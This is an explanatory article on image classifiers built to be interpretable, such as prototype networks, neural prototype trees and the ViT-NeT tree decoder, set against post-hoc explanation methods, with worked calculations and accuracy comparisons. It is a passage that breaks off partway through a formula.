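# Prototype trees, neural tree decoders and other networks built to be interpretable, compared with post-hoc explanation

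## What is the difference between building an explanation in and adding one afterwards?

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a label, such as the species of a bird. The most accurate classifiers are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic whose constants, called weights, are learned from labelled examples. Nobody can tell from the weights why a network produced a particular label. One way to explain the label is to train the network as usual, then use a separate method to produce an account of what it did. This account is called a post-hoc explanation. The other way is to design the network to compute its label through steps a person can read, which then serve as the explanation. Such a network is called ante-hoc interpretable, or interpretable by design.

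Research on these designs relies heavily on images. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) collected 53 papers on one prominent family of these designs, and 42 of those papers concerned images. Findings about photographs of birds may not apply to text or sensor readings.

### From pixels to class scores

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, enters the network as a block of about 150,000 numbers. A convolutional network slides small filters across this block. Each filter computes the same weighted sum at every position, and the results form a new picture for the next layer to filter. After many layers, the picture has shrunk to a grid of perhaps 7 by 7 positions, each holding a feature vector, which is a list of several hundred numbers. The part of the network that does this is called the backbone. Developers usually start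 from a backbone already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Each feature vector in the grid is called a latent patch, and it nominally describes one region of the photograph.

An ordinary classifier averages the 49 latent patches into a single vector, then computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the vector's entries. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one.

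The pixels and the class scores are easy to understand, but the layers between them are hard to interpret. Early layers respond to edges and deeper ones to increasingly complex patterns, a finding from 2014 that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, place near the start of modern attempts to look inside these networks. Often, a single number in a feature vector doesn't stand for one recognisable thing, such as a beak. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) describes a neuron in a well-known image classifier that responds to a mix of dog noses and metal poles. One explanation is that networks spread each feature over many neurons, so the meaning is in combinations of numbers. A diagnostic model may also have millions of weights. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, point out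 that this is far more than short-term memory can hold, so a doctor would learn nothing by inspecting them.

### What an explanation can be true of

The most familiar post-hoc explanation for images is the saliency map, a picture that marks the pixels that mattered most to a chosen class score. A common method takes the derivative of the score with respect to each pixel and counts a pixel as important if a tiny change in it would change the score a lot. Another kind of post-hoc explanation uses a surrogate, a small readable model trained to copy the network's predictions. A saliency map is called a local explanation because it concerns one prediction, while a surrogate that stands in for the network on every input is a global explanation because it describes the whole model.

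The decision tree, a branching chart of yes-or-no tests, is the standard example of a model that needs neither a built-in explanation nor one added afterwards. An input starts at the top, follows the branch that matches each test result, and ends at a leaf, which holds the predicted class. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gives the example of a node containing all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. The path an input takes is a local explanation and the full chart is a global one, and both are the computation the model performs.

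Lipton also supplies the strictest test of readability, simulatability. A model passes if a person can take the input and the model's weights and work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. A person can follow a single prediction from a tree without understanding the whole tree, because a tree with eight full levels contains 255 decisions but uses only eight of them for any one patient. Lipton concluded that no type of model is inherently readable, since a deep enough tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

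A readable explanation can still misreport what the model computed. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reports the model's actual computation, and plausible to the degree that it convinces people. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on distinguishing faithfulness from plausibility. They give the example of an extra component that learns to write explanations by imitating ones written by humans. Its output may be very persuasive, but nothing ties it to the prediction. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible case for a judge who relies on a model's prediction of reoffending. Fidelity is a weaker property than faithfulness. It is the share of inputs on which a simplified model predicts the same class as the original. It is easy to measure, which probably accounts for some of its appeal, but it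 compares only the models' predictions, not how they reached them.

### Rudin's argument and the usual reply

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known case against post-hoc explanation. A black box is a model too complicated or too secret for anyone to follow. An explanation completely faithful to it would equal the model, so one could use the explanation instead. People who rely on post-hoc methods keep the black box, so their explanations must differ from it somewhere. If a surrogate model agrees with the original on 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and the user cannot know whether the case at hand is one of them.

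Even a surrogate with high fidelity, whose predictions closely match the original model's, can give a false account of how that model computes them. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history but not race. In the data Rudin worked with, race correlates with both, so a surrogate that used race could copy such a model's predictions rather well. The resulting explanation would be that the model predicts an arrest because the person is black, which is false because the model does not use race.

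Rudin recommends using a readable model from the start wherever the stakes are high. Her main example is a list of three if-then rules about age, sex and prior offences. On data from Broward County in Florida, it predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use, which takes in more than 130 factors. She also suggested a legal rule that would forbid deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. She expects that such models often exist, because finite data usually permit many different models of nearly equal accuracy, and a large enough set of them probably contains a readable one.

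The argument about equality works only against a surrogate that claims to reproduce the whole model. A statement such as "this model never uses the applicant's age" can be exactly right about a model without being a copy of it. The argument therefore shows that a post-hoc explanation must be incomplete or sometimes wrong, which is still a problem if the user cannot tell which. Whether a readable alternative exists is an empirical question, and Rudin's evidence that one does is much stronger for tables with meaningful columns than for images. For images, she claims only that *some* forms of interpretability can go into a network without loss of accuracy.

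Defenders of post-hoc methods usually reply that these methods explain the model one already has. In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) write that companies often choose an existing general-purpose network and consider explanations later, and that many lack the expertise to build an interpretable one. Without post-hoc methods, these companies would still have black boxes, but no explanations of them. Hatherley and colleagues add that an approximate explanation can still be informative. A doctor who can predict how the output would change with the input has some causal understanding of the system, even if the explanation does not reproduce the model's calculation. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, makes a similar point about science, which has always used simplified models, and asks only that researchers treat the explanation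 as a hypothesis and test it.

That last condition is important. In drug discovery a laboratory experiment can expose a bad explanation, but a judge who reads one before a bail hearing has no such check, and Rudin had this kind of case in mind. So the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, because she is writing about which model to build, while much of the reply is about what to do with a model that somebody else has built.

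A sharper objection, from Jacovi and Goldberg, is that calling a model "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs the same tests as any post-hoc method. One reason for suspicion, according to Madsen and colleagues, is that designers often constrain only part of a network and leave the rest opaque. The dispute has since reached language models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-billion-parameter model trained with a built-in layer of human-readable concepts.

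### ProtoPNet: this part looks like that part

Rudin's three rules work because they test age and prior offences, which mean something before any training starts. A single pixel value has no such meaning, so a decision tree that tested single pixels would be readable but nearly useless. A readable image model therefore has to learn the features it tests for. Most later designs descend from the prototypical part network, or ProtoPNet. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) modelled it on how a birdwatcher might justify an identification, by saying that the head and wing bars look like those of a clay-coloured sparrow.

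They tested it on two collections of photographs often used in this field. CUB-200-2011 (CUB) holds 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, and Stanford Cars covers 196 car models. Both tasks are fine-grained, meaning the classes share a general shape and differ in details, which suits a method that compares parts.

ProtoPNet keeps an ordinary backbone and changes what comes after it. In place of the averaging step it has a set of prototypes, learned vectors of the same length as a latent patch. Each class gets ten. To classify a bird, the network measures the squared distance d² between a prototype and each of the 49 latent patches, and converts every distance into a similarity score:

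similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

Here ε is a small constant that keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. The score falls towards zero as the distance grows and climbs steeply when a patch comes very close. With ε at 0.0001, a squared distance of 0.012 gives a score of about 4.4, and a squared distance of 0.0014 gives about 6.5. The network keeps only the highest of the 49 scores, which measures how strongly the part appears *somewhere* in the picture. The software uses the position of the patch with that score to highlight the region for the user.

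Each class score is then a weighted sum of the similarity scores. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker scores 6.499 against a prototype of that species' head and 4.392 against one of its wing. The network computes the weighted sum for every species, and the red-bellied woodpecker's is the highest. The user sees the prototypes, the matching regions and the points each match adds. Rudin, one of the network's designers, stresses that these comparisons are the ones that produced the prediction.

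Training runs in three stages, and developers can cycle through them more than once.

1. Gradient descent, the usual method of small repeated corrections, adjusts the backbone and the prototypes together. Besides the ordinary penalty for wrong predictions there are two extra terms. The cluster cost is the squared distance from an image's closest latent patch to the closest prototype of its own class, averaged over the training images, and training pushes it down. The separation cost does the reverse for prototypes of other classes. The final weights stay frozen at 1 between a prototype and its own class and at −0.5 between a prototype and any other class, so a close match with the wrong species costs the right one points.
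2. Projection replaces each prototype with the nearest latent patch from a training image of the same class. Until then a prototype is just a point in the backbone's feature space and there is no picture of it to show. Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, projection leaves a correct prediction unchanged if the prototypes move only slightly and the top class leads by a wide enough margin.
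3. With everything else fixed, an optimiser adjusts the final weights and penalises those between prototypes and other classes, which pushes the −0.5s towards zero. The aim is a network that relies less on reasoning of the form "this is a woodpecker because it does not resemble a sparrow".

On cropped CUB photographs, the networks with prototypes were at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the same backbones without them, and with two of the six backbones they were more accurate.

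The obvious problem with the scoring sheet is its length. Ten prototypes for each of 200 species make 2,000, which Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020), in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, count as 2,000 local decisions for a single photograph. Rudin herself cites the old psychological estimate that people can handle seven things at once, give or take two. Checking only the winning species takes ten comparisons, which is manageable. Finding out why it beat the other 199 means going through their prototypes as well, and a global explanation would have to cover all 2,000 along with 400,000 final weights, even if many of those weights are close to zero. Much of this is repetition. As Elhadri and colleagues observe, some parts distinguish a group of species rather than a single one, so a fixed quota of prototypes per class leads the network to learn near-duplicates.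 Nauta and colleagues therefore moved the prototypes into the nodes of a decision tree, where many classes can share one test and each input goes through only the tests on its own path.

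## How does a neural prototype tree classify an image, and how is it made readable?

The neural prototype tree, or ProtoTree, consists of a backbone followed by a binary decision tree with one prototype at each node. Nauta and colleagues compare it to *Guess Who?*, a board game in which a player asks yes-or-no questions about appearance to work out which of 24 faces the opponent has in mind. In one of their examples, a photograph reaches the leaf for the scarlet tanager because it contains one patch matching a red chest, another matching a black wing, and none matching a black stripe near the eye.

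Unlike in ProtoPNet, no prototype belongs to a particular class, so very different birds can share one. In one tree, the mallard and the ruby-throated hummingbird share a green prototype. The tree also makes it easier to explain why a photograph received one label and not another. The paths to any two leaves separate at exactly one node, and if each photograph follows a single path, the test at that node determines which of the two leaves it can reach. Nauta and colleagues expect this to help with error analysis, because someone can trace a misclassified bird's path back to the test that sent it the wrong way.

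A newly trained ProtoTree is still a soft tree, which sends every photograph down every branch with a weight on each, and more than half of its nodes may do nothing useful. Three later steps make it readable. Pruning removes the useless nodes, projection gives each remaining prototype a picture, and hardening reduces the many weighted paths to one.

### From latent patches to class probabilities

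For bird photographs, Nauta and colleagues used a ResNet-50 backbone, a common convolutional network with 50 layers. It produces the usual 49 latent patches, each with 2,048 numbers. One added layer shortens each patch to 256 numbers between 0 and 1, and each prototype is also a list of 256 numbers.

At each node, the program measures the distance between the prototype and all 49 latent patches. This is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between the two lists. Only the smallest of the 49 distances, d, matters after that. It sets the weight on the right-hand branch:

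weight to the right = exp(−d)

The left-hand branch gets the remaining weight, so the two weights add up to one. Going right means the part is present in the photograph, and going left means it is absent. If a latent patch coincides with the prototype, the distance d is zero and all the weight goes right. As the nearest patch gets further from the prototype, more of the weight moves to the left.

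The natural cut-off for reading each node as a yes-or-no test is a weight of 0.5. Since exp(−d) equals 0.5 when d is the natural logarithm of 2, "present" then means that at least one latent patch lies less than about 0.693 from the prototype. This is a strict standard, because a patch that differs from the prototype by the same amount in all 256 numbers passes only if that amount is below 0.043, on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula is also asymmetric, since a weight of 0.9 on "present" needs a distance of 0.105 or less, while the same weight on "absent" needs a distance of at least 2.303. A node has no adjustable threshold, so the backbone has to learn features that put the photographs at suitable distances.

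As in ProtoPNet, a match counts wherever it occurs in the picture, so two nodes on the same path can match the same patch.

A tree with three nodes and four leaves illustrates the calculation. Suppose it distinguishes species A, B and C, and a photograph's nearest latent patch lies 0.105 from the root's prototype. The weight to the right is exp(−0.105), or 0.90, which leaves 0.10 for the left. At the right child, the distance is 0.223, which gives 0.80 to the right and 0.20 to the left. At the left child, the distance is 1.609, which gives 0.20 to the right and 0.80 to the left. The weight that reaches a leaf is the product of the weights along its path. Each leaf also holds a probability for each species, learned in training and the same for every photograph.

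| Leaf (turns from the root) | Weight that reaches it | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right, right | 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| right, left | 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| left, right | 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| left, left | 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

The prediction is the average of the four leaves, weighted by the second column. For species A it is 0.72 × 0.90 + 0.18 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.05 + 0.08 × 0.10 = 0.675. The same calculation gives 0.189 for B and 0.136 for C, so the tree predicts A.

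The photograph affects this calculation only through the three distances. A full-sized tree works the same way with about 200 nodes, so the backbone, however complicated, can influence the prediction only through one number per node.

At each left-hand branch, the absence of a part counts as evidence. ProtoPNet's last training stage is designed to reduce this kind of reasoning, but a tree requires it. Every binary tree has one leaf reached only by left turns, so the full explanation for the species in that leaf is a list of parts that the photograph lacks.

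### Training the prototypes and the leaves

The branches are soft so that the tree can be trained by gradient descent, which uses how the error responds to a tiny change in each learned number. With yes-or-no branches, a tiny change to a prototype would usually leave every photograph on the same path, so the error wouldn't change. In a soft tree, the same change slightly shifts the branch weights and therefore the prediction.

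The error measure is the cross-entropy, which for one photograph is minus the logarithm of the probability that the tree assigns to the correct class. If the photograph in the example shows species A, the tree gives the correct class a probability of 0.675, so the error is 0.393. Moving the root's prototype onto the nearest latent patch would send the full weight to the right, raise A's probability to 0.74 and cut the error to 0.301. If the bird were a C, a larger distance would reduce the error, because the left half of the tree gives C a probability of 0.82 and the right half only 0.06. Over many photographs, gradient descent therefore pulls a prototype towards patches that occur in the species to its right and pushes it away from patches that occur in the species to its left. This process produces the grouping of species, since Nauta and colleagues supply only the class labels and no family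 tree of birds.

ProtoTree trains with cross-entropy loss alone, without ProtoPNet's two extra penalty terms. A right-hand branch can have a weight near 1 only if some image patch is very close to the prototype, so minimizing cross-entropy already moves patches and prototypes closer together.

Nauta and colleagues start from a pretrained backbone and keep nearly all of it frozen for the first 30 epochs, or passes through the training photographs, while they train the prototypes and the last layers. They then train the whole network until epoch 100 on CUB and epoch 500 on Stanford Cars. In a tree with 255 nodes, the parts a person can read are the prototypes, with about 65,000 learned numbers, and the leaves, with about 51,000. Together these are about half a percent of the network's learned numbers, since the backbone and the added layer have 24 million.

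Gradient descent could set the leaf probabilities too, but when Nauta and colleagues tried this, the tree classified less well. They suspect that learning everything at once makes the optimisation too complex. Instead they adapted a rule from earlier work on soft trees that needs no derivatives. Each leaf keeps a score for every class, and the softmax function turns these scores into the leaf's probabilities. To update a leaf's score for class k, the rule goes through all the training photographs of class k and adds up this fraction:

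(weight that reaches the leaf × the leaf's current probability for k) ÷ (the whole tree's probability for k)

The fraction divides the leaf's contribution to the correct answer by the total from all leaves. The result is the leaf's share of the credit, and the shares for one photograph add up to one. If the photograph in the example shows an A, the right-right leaf receives 0.648 ÷ 0.675, or 96% of the credit. If it shows a B, the right-right leaf receives only 19% and the right-left leaf 76%, even though four times as much of the photograph's weight reached the right-right leaf. A leaf whose prediction already leans towards B receives most of the credit for B, which shifts its prediction further towards B.

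In its original form, the rule needs a separate pass through the data in every epoch. Nauta and colleagues removed this extra pass by updating the leaf scores while they train the rest of the network. They split the training photographs into B mini-batches, small groups that the network processes together. After each mini-batch, gradient descent adjusts the backbone and the prototypes. Every leaf score then loses 1/B of its value at the start of the epoch and gains the credit from that mini-batch, so by the end of the epoch the new credit has replaced the old score. This roughly halves the training time, because the program computes each prediction once per epoch instead of twice. It also means that the leaf scores adjust to each change in the prototypes as it happens.

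When training starts, all the scores are zero, so every leaf gives each of the 200 bird species a probability of 0.005. Because the prediction is then the same whatever route a photograph takes, the first mini-batch can change only the leaves. The prototypes start at random values and send different photographs to the leaves in slightly different proportions, and the leaves begin to specialise from these small differences.

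After training, most leaves either give nearly all the probability to one class or spread it about equally over all classes. Nauta and colleagues attribute this to the training labels, which put all the probability on one class. The softmax function probably sharpens the division, because it exponentiates the scores. With 200 species, a leaf with ten photographs' worth of credit for one species and none for the others gives that species a probability of 0.99, while a leaf that never receives any credit stays at 0.005 for each species.

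### Pruning the useless nodes

A leaf that gives all classes the same probability adds the same amount to each of them, so it can't change which class scores highest. Nauta and colleagues remove every leaf whose largest probability is at most 0.01, twice the uniform value for 200 species. When pruning removes all the leaves below a node, it also removes the node and its prototype. The parent node then has only one branch left, so its test is no longer needed and the remaining branch replaces it. In the three-node example, if both leaves below the left child were uniform, pruning would remove the left child and the root, leaving only the test at the right child.

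On CUB, a tree of height 9 (at most nine tests on any path) starts with 511 prototypes. Pruning leaves about 202, and accuracy stays at 82.2%. On Stanford Cars, pruning shrinks a tree of height 11 from 2,047 prototypes to about 195, and accuracy stays at 86.6%. Trees this small are easy to print whole. They are also about as small as they can be if every class is to have its own leaf, because a binary tree has one more leaf than it has tests. The pruned CUB tree has about 203 leaves for 200 species, and the pruned Cars tree has about 196 for 196 car models.

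Nauta and colleagues also varied the height, training five trees at each setting. The accuracies below are averages after pruning and projection.

| Maximum height | Prototypes before pruning | Kept on CUB | Accuracy on CUB | Kept on Cars | Accuracy on Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 127 | 41.8% | 127 | 53.8% |
| 8 | 255 | 200 | 81.0% | 195 | 85.0% |
| 9 | 511 | 202 | 82.2% | 195 | 85.6% |
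| 10 | 1,023 | 203 | 82.0% | 196 | 86.1% |
| 11 | 2,047 | 207 | 82.4% | 195 | 86.6% |

A tree of height 7 has only 128 leaves. With one species per leaf, it could recognise at most 128 of the 200 bird species, and in practice it does much worse. From height 8 onwards, there are enough leaves for every species, and the number of prototypes left after pruning hardly changes. The extra height allows more freedom in the shape of the tree, because pruning can leave some branches long and others short. This helps more with cars than with birds. Nauta and colleagues tentatively suggest that car models share fewer parts, so a lopsided tree with fewer shared prototypes suits them better.

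### Giving each prototype a picture

After pruning, a prototype is still a list of 256 numbers. As in ProtoPNet, projection replaces it with the nearest latent patch from a training photograph. To choose which part of the photograph to display, the program computes exp(−distance) between the prototype and each of the photograph's 49 latent patches. It then enlarges the resulting 7 by 7 map to the size of the photograph and cuts out a rectangle at the position of the nearest patch.

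ProtoPNet repeats the projection every ten epochs during training. ProtoTree needs it only once, at the end, because by then its prototypes are very close to real patches, at an average distance of 0.002 on CUB. Moving a prototype by 0.002 can't change its distance to any latent patch by more than 0.002, so the weight to the right changes by at most 0.2%. Average accuracy therefore barely changed, from 82.192% before projection to 82.199% after it. After projection, the tree routes new photographs using exactly the latent patch whose picture is shown at the node, which is why Nauta and colleagues claim that the picture is a faithful explanation.

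The nearest patch in the whole training set sometimes belongs to a species whose leaf is in a different part of the tree. Nauta and colleagues therefore search only photographs of species with a leaf somewhere below the node, as the supplement to their paper explains. In one case the prototype represents a white belly, and a person may find the match with a new bird easier to see if the example shows a species that could still be the answer at that node. The restriction makes the average distance only about 0.00006 longer and leaves accuracy unchanged to two decimal places.

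Nauta and colleagues inspected the pictured prototypes and found that most made visual sense, but those near the root were sometimes unclear. They think this is because the tree is binary, so a single patch at the root has to divide all the species into two groups. Few visible parts of a bird would do that neatly. They suggest addressing this with trees that have several prototypes and more than two branches per node.

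### Reducing many paths to one

Even a pruned soft tree uses all of its roughly 200 nodes for every prediction, which is too many for a person to follow. Nauta and colleagues tried two rules for hardening it. Both change only how the tree makes a prediction, leaving the backbone, prototypes and leaves the same.

- **Most probable path:** compute the weight that reaches every leaf, and use only the leaf with the largest.
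- **Greedy path:** start at the root, turn right if the weight to the right is above 0.5 and left otherwise, and repeat until a leaf is reached.

In the three-node example, both rules end at the right-right leaf and predict A, as the soft tree does. But the probability of A rises from 0.675 to 0.90 because the other leaves no longer contribute. A hard tree can therefore predict the same class as the soft tree with a higher probability. Fidelity doesn't measure this difference because it counts only matching classes.

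The two rules can also choose different leaves. Suppose the root puts a weight of 0.55 on the right and 0.45 on the left. The right child splits its share 0.52 to 0.48, and the left child splits its share 0.95 to 0.05. The greedy rule turns right at the root and ends at a leaf with a weight of 0.55 × 0.52, or 0.286. The most probable path goes left, to a leaf with a weight of 0.45 × 0.95, or about 0.428.

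Whether the greedy rule or the most probable path matches the soft tree depends on which species the leaves stand for. If both leaves on the right stand for the same species, the soft tree predicts that species because their combined weight is 0.55, and the greedy rule gives the same answer. If all the leaves stand for different species, the soft tree agrees with the most probable path. This case should be much more common, because pruned trees have about one leaf per class.

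The measurements fit this expectation. On CUB, the most probable path gives the same class as the soft tree for 99.9% of test photographs, and the greedy path does so for 98.7%. Accuracy is 82.20% for the soft tree, 82.19% for the most probable path and 82.07% for the greedy path. The greedy path therefore changes the predicted class for 13 in every 1,000 photographs, but gives only about one fewer correct answer. Most of the changes must replace one wrong answer with another, or correct about as many answers as they make wrong. On Stanford Cars, the most probable path agrees with the soft tree for 100.0% of test photographs and the greedy path for 99.2%, and accuracy falls by at most 0.15 percentage points.

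The most probable path reproduces the soft tree more closely, but a person can follow only the greedy path from the root, using distances that the program supplies. To find the most probable path, the program must calculate the distances at all 200 or so nodes and compare the weights of all the leaves. It then displays only the handful of nodes on the chosen path. A reader who starts at the root and turns right wherever the part is present is following the greedy rule, and may reach a different leaf. In the example where the rules disagree, the root's prototype counts as present at the usual cut-off, yet the displayed path would go left. Such disagreements are rare on CUB, where the two rules give different classes for a little over 1% of photographs.

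Under either rule, a CUB photograph passes through 8.3 tests on average, with a range from three to nine. For cars the average is 8.6, with a range from four to 11. These averages are close to the minimum possible. A yes-or-no test can at best halve the number of candidates, so singling out one of 200 equally common species takes at least 7.6 tests on average.

For one photograph of a white-breasted nuthatch, the greedy path includes matches for a dark tail, a contrasting eye, a patch of sky, a white chest and a blue-grey wing. The path is short enough to check by eye, and a reader can quickly see that the tree used the sky, which is not part of the bird.

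However, a greedy tree follows a single path, so it can't recover from a mistake at any node. A soft tree keeps some weight on both branches when a test is uncertain, so later nodes can still change the prediction. If mistakes at different nodes were independent, a greedy tree with about eight tests per photograph would need each test to be right nearly 98% of the time to reach 82% accuracy.

### How accurate the trees are

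A single ProtoTree reached 82.2% accuracy on CUB, with a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points over five training runs, and 86.6% on Stanford Cars. Nauta and colleagues also trained several trees separately and averaged their predictions. This raised accuracy to 86.6% on CUB and 90.3% on Stanford Cars with three trees, and to 87.2% and 91.5% with five.

On CUB, five trees come close to the best ordinary network in the comparison, which scored 87.5% on photographs of the same size. On Stanford Cars, the best ordinary network scored 93.8%, more than two points above the five trees. An ensemble also gives the reader more to follow than a single tree. If all five trees are hard, a bird's label can depend on up to 45 tests, and the complete model has about 1,000 prototypes. The five paths can also lead to different labels, and the explanation then has to include the disagreement.

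Nauta and colleagues also report that ProtoTree outperforms ProtoPNet, which they list at 79.2% on CUB and 86.1% on Stanford Cars. The three-point difference on CUB is weak evidence for the value of a tree, because the two networks had different backbones and training. Chen and colleagues obtained 79.2% with a ResNet-34 pretrained on ImageNet's everyday photographs, and ResNet-34 is a smaller relative of ResNet-50. ProtoTree's backbone for birds was pretrained on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants and animals, which gave it an advantage in telling species apart.

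ProtoPNet also had an advantage because Chen and colleagues tested it on photographs cropped to the bird, while Nauta and colleagues tested ProtoTree on uncropped ones. Three ProtoPNets with other backbones scored only 72.7% to 75.7% on full photographs. The published figures aren't enough to separate these effects.

The results on Stanford Cars are a little easier to compare, because ProtoTree's backbone for cars was also pretrained on ImageNet. ProtoTree leads by only half a percentage point there, still with the larger backbone. Ensembles of ProtoTrees do not always lead. On cars, three ProtoPNets together scored 91.4%, compared with 90.3% for three ProtoTrees.

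A fairer comparison would train both designs on the same backbone. Moffett, Willard and colleagues did this for five prototype networks, including ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, in *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)*. They mainly studied how to measure the match between a prototype and a latent patch, and tried both Euclidean distance and cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. For each combination, they searched automatically for good training settings within a limited computing budget. The *Appendix for Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)* (2026) gives the detailed results. The CUB results below use the settings that did best on validation photographs.

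| Backbone | ProtoPNet, Euclidean | ProtoTree, Euclidean | ProtoPNet, cosine | ProtoTree, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (iNaturalist) | 84.5% | 73.6% | 86.5% | 82.5% |
| DenseNet-161 | 69.2% | 40.5% | 78.6% | 64.2% |
| VGG-19 | 69.2% | 12.4% | 73.4% | 57.0% |

ProtoPNet outperforms the tree in every row, which reverses the published ranking. With Euclidean distance, as Nauta and colleagues designed it, the tree trails ProtoPNet by 11 points on the best backbone and almost fails on the worst.

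These figures probably make the tree look worse than it is. Moffett and colleagues warn that their models are not fully optimised and mainly show how easy each design is to train. Their 73.6% is also well below the 82.2% that Nauta and colleagues obtained with the same type of backbone and the same tree height, so the search evidently missed the settings that suit ProtoTree best. Two of ProtoPNet's designers, Barnett and Rudin, co-wrote the paper, but its argument is about cosine similarity and doesn't depend on ProtoPNet beating the tree. The safest reading is that ProtoTree is harder to train than ProtoPNet, and that its published lead came at least partly from the backbone.

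Researchers can examine a ProtoTree without training one. Xu-Darme, Varasse and colleagues (2024) reimplemented the design in *CaBRNet, An Open-Source Library For Developing And Evaluating Case-Based Reasoning Models* and published six trained trees, of heights 9 and 10, that classify bird photographs. Their library can also load trees trained with the original code.

ProtoTree is still smaller than ProtoPNet in the matched comparison. In Moffett and colleagues' best pairing, with cosine similarity and the iNaturalist backbone, ProtoTree had 199 prototypes to ProtoPNet's 829 but was four points less accurate.

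## How does the ViT-NeT tree decoder work, and how readable is it?

In *ViT-NeT* (2022), Kim, Nam and Ko placed a tree of prototypes on top of a vision transformer. The combined model classifies birds much more accurately than ProtoTree. Its branches and leaves also compute much more, and most of that extra computation has no picture that a person could inspect.

### How attention mixes the patches

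A vision transformer cuts a photograph into small squares and turns each square into a vector that also encodes its position. A stack of layers then updates all the vectors. In each layer, a step known as self-attention adds to every patch a weighted average of information from all the patches:

new vector of patch i = old vector of patch i + Σⱼ aᵢⱼ × vⱼ

Here vⱼ is a vector that the network computes from patch j, and the attention weight aᵢⱼ sets how much of it patch i receives. The network computes these weights for each photograph by comparing its patches. For each patch i, the weights are positive and add up to one. A single layer can therefore carry information from a bird in the centre to a patch of sky in the corner, whereas information crosses the picture more gradually in a convolutional network.

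Many vision transformers also have a class token, an extra vector that belongs to no region but collects information from the patches, and the network predicts the label from it. Kim and colleagues' main backbone, the Swin Transformer, has no class token and averages its patches at the end. It limits attention to windows, but for CUB photographs the window in the last stage covers the whole 14 by 14 grid, so every latent patch that reaches the tree can contain information from anywhere in the photograph.

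Kim and colleagues chose a tree because they wanted a sequence of readable decisions instead of a heat map of attention. Such heat maps, a common way to explain a transformer, show its attention weights averaged over the layers. Kim and colleagues argue that each layer focuses on different patches, so a simple average ignores the layers' different roles and can hide important signals. They also warn that ambiguous maps can suggest false connections between patches. In *ViTree*, Lao, Liu and colleagues (2024) add that a map of where a network focused does not explain how it reached its decision. For example, a bright spot on a wing could accompany a prediction of almost any species.

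### Where a patch's information comes from

A prototype tree avoids attention maps, but attention has already mixed information between the patches it uses. Zhang, Nejdl and Tang (2026) point out in *SAP-ViT* that a patch's position need not show which region supplied its information. A prototype might match a patch showing grass because the patch holds information about the dog standing there. They trained a separate module to trace such information back to the input, and describe its results as approximate.

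Early studies were fairly reassuring about whether patches stay tied to their positions in the image. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) found that patches in the later layers of several transformers still most resembled the input at their own position, more clearly than in a convolutional ResNet. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2022) found that spatial information survives in every layer except the last. But a patch can resemble the input at its own position and still carry information from other positions.

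Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, tested more directly where the information about the class ends up. They applied the layer that normally turns the class token into class scores to each patch, then compared the correct class's average score on the object with its average on the background. With ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, the object scored higher in 98.4% of photographs. With DeiT-S, a smaller transformer with a different training recipe, it did so in only 1.4%, and with the still smaller DeiT-Ti in 4.1%. All three networks classify accurately. Schaffer and colleagues also prove that, for a simple task, a one-layer transformer can carry out the best possible classification rule with either pattern, so accuracy can't show which pattern a network has. However, the scoring layer was never trained on single patches, so a low score on the bird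 does not prove that its patches lack information about the species.

In *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026) traced one way that class information reaches the background. They studied DINOv2-L, a large transformer trained without labels, on 100 photographs. In some photographs, the class token attends more to certain background patches than to any patch of the object. They found that these background patches first attend heavily to the class token around layers 13 to 15, giving it up to 40% of their attention. A few layers later, the patches' vectors become abnormally long, and after that the class token begins to attend more to them.

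To test whether the first step causes the others, Ma and colleagues capped the share of attention that any patch could give to the class token. A 10% cap reduced the average length of the abnormal vectors from 523 to 173. Blocking this attention completely reduced the average to 124, while the vectors of other patches shrank by less than 10%. The class token also drew about 60% less on the abnormal patches, although the researchers had not restricted attention in that direction. This is good evidence of a causal route, but a Swin backbone has no class token and therefore lacks this route. Its patches can still exchange information directly.

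### From the root to the leaves

The backbone's final grid of latent patches, z₁, enters the tree at the root, which is node 1. Each node i has one prototype, Pᵢ. ProtoTree sets its branch weights with exp(−distance), but Kim and colleagues use the similarity score from ProtoPNet:

N(zᵢ) = the maximum, over all patches z in the grid zᵢ, of log((‖z − Pᵢ‖² + 1) / (‖z − Pᵢ‖² + ε))

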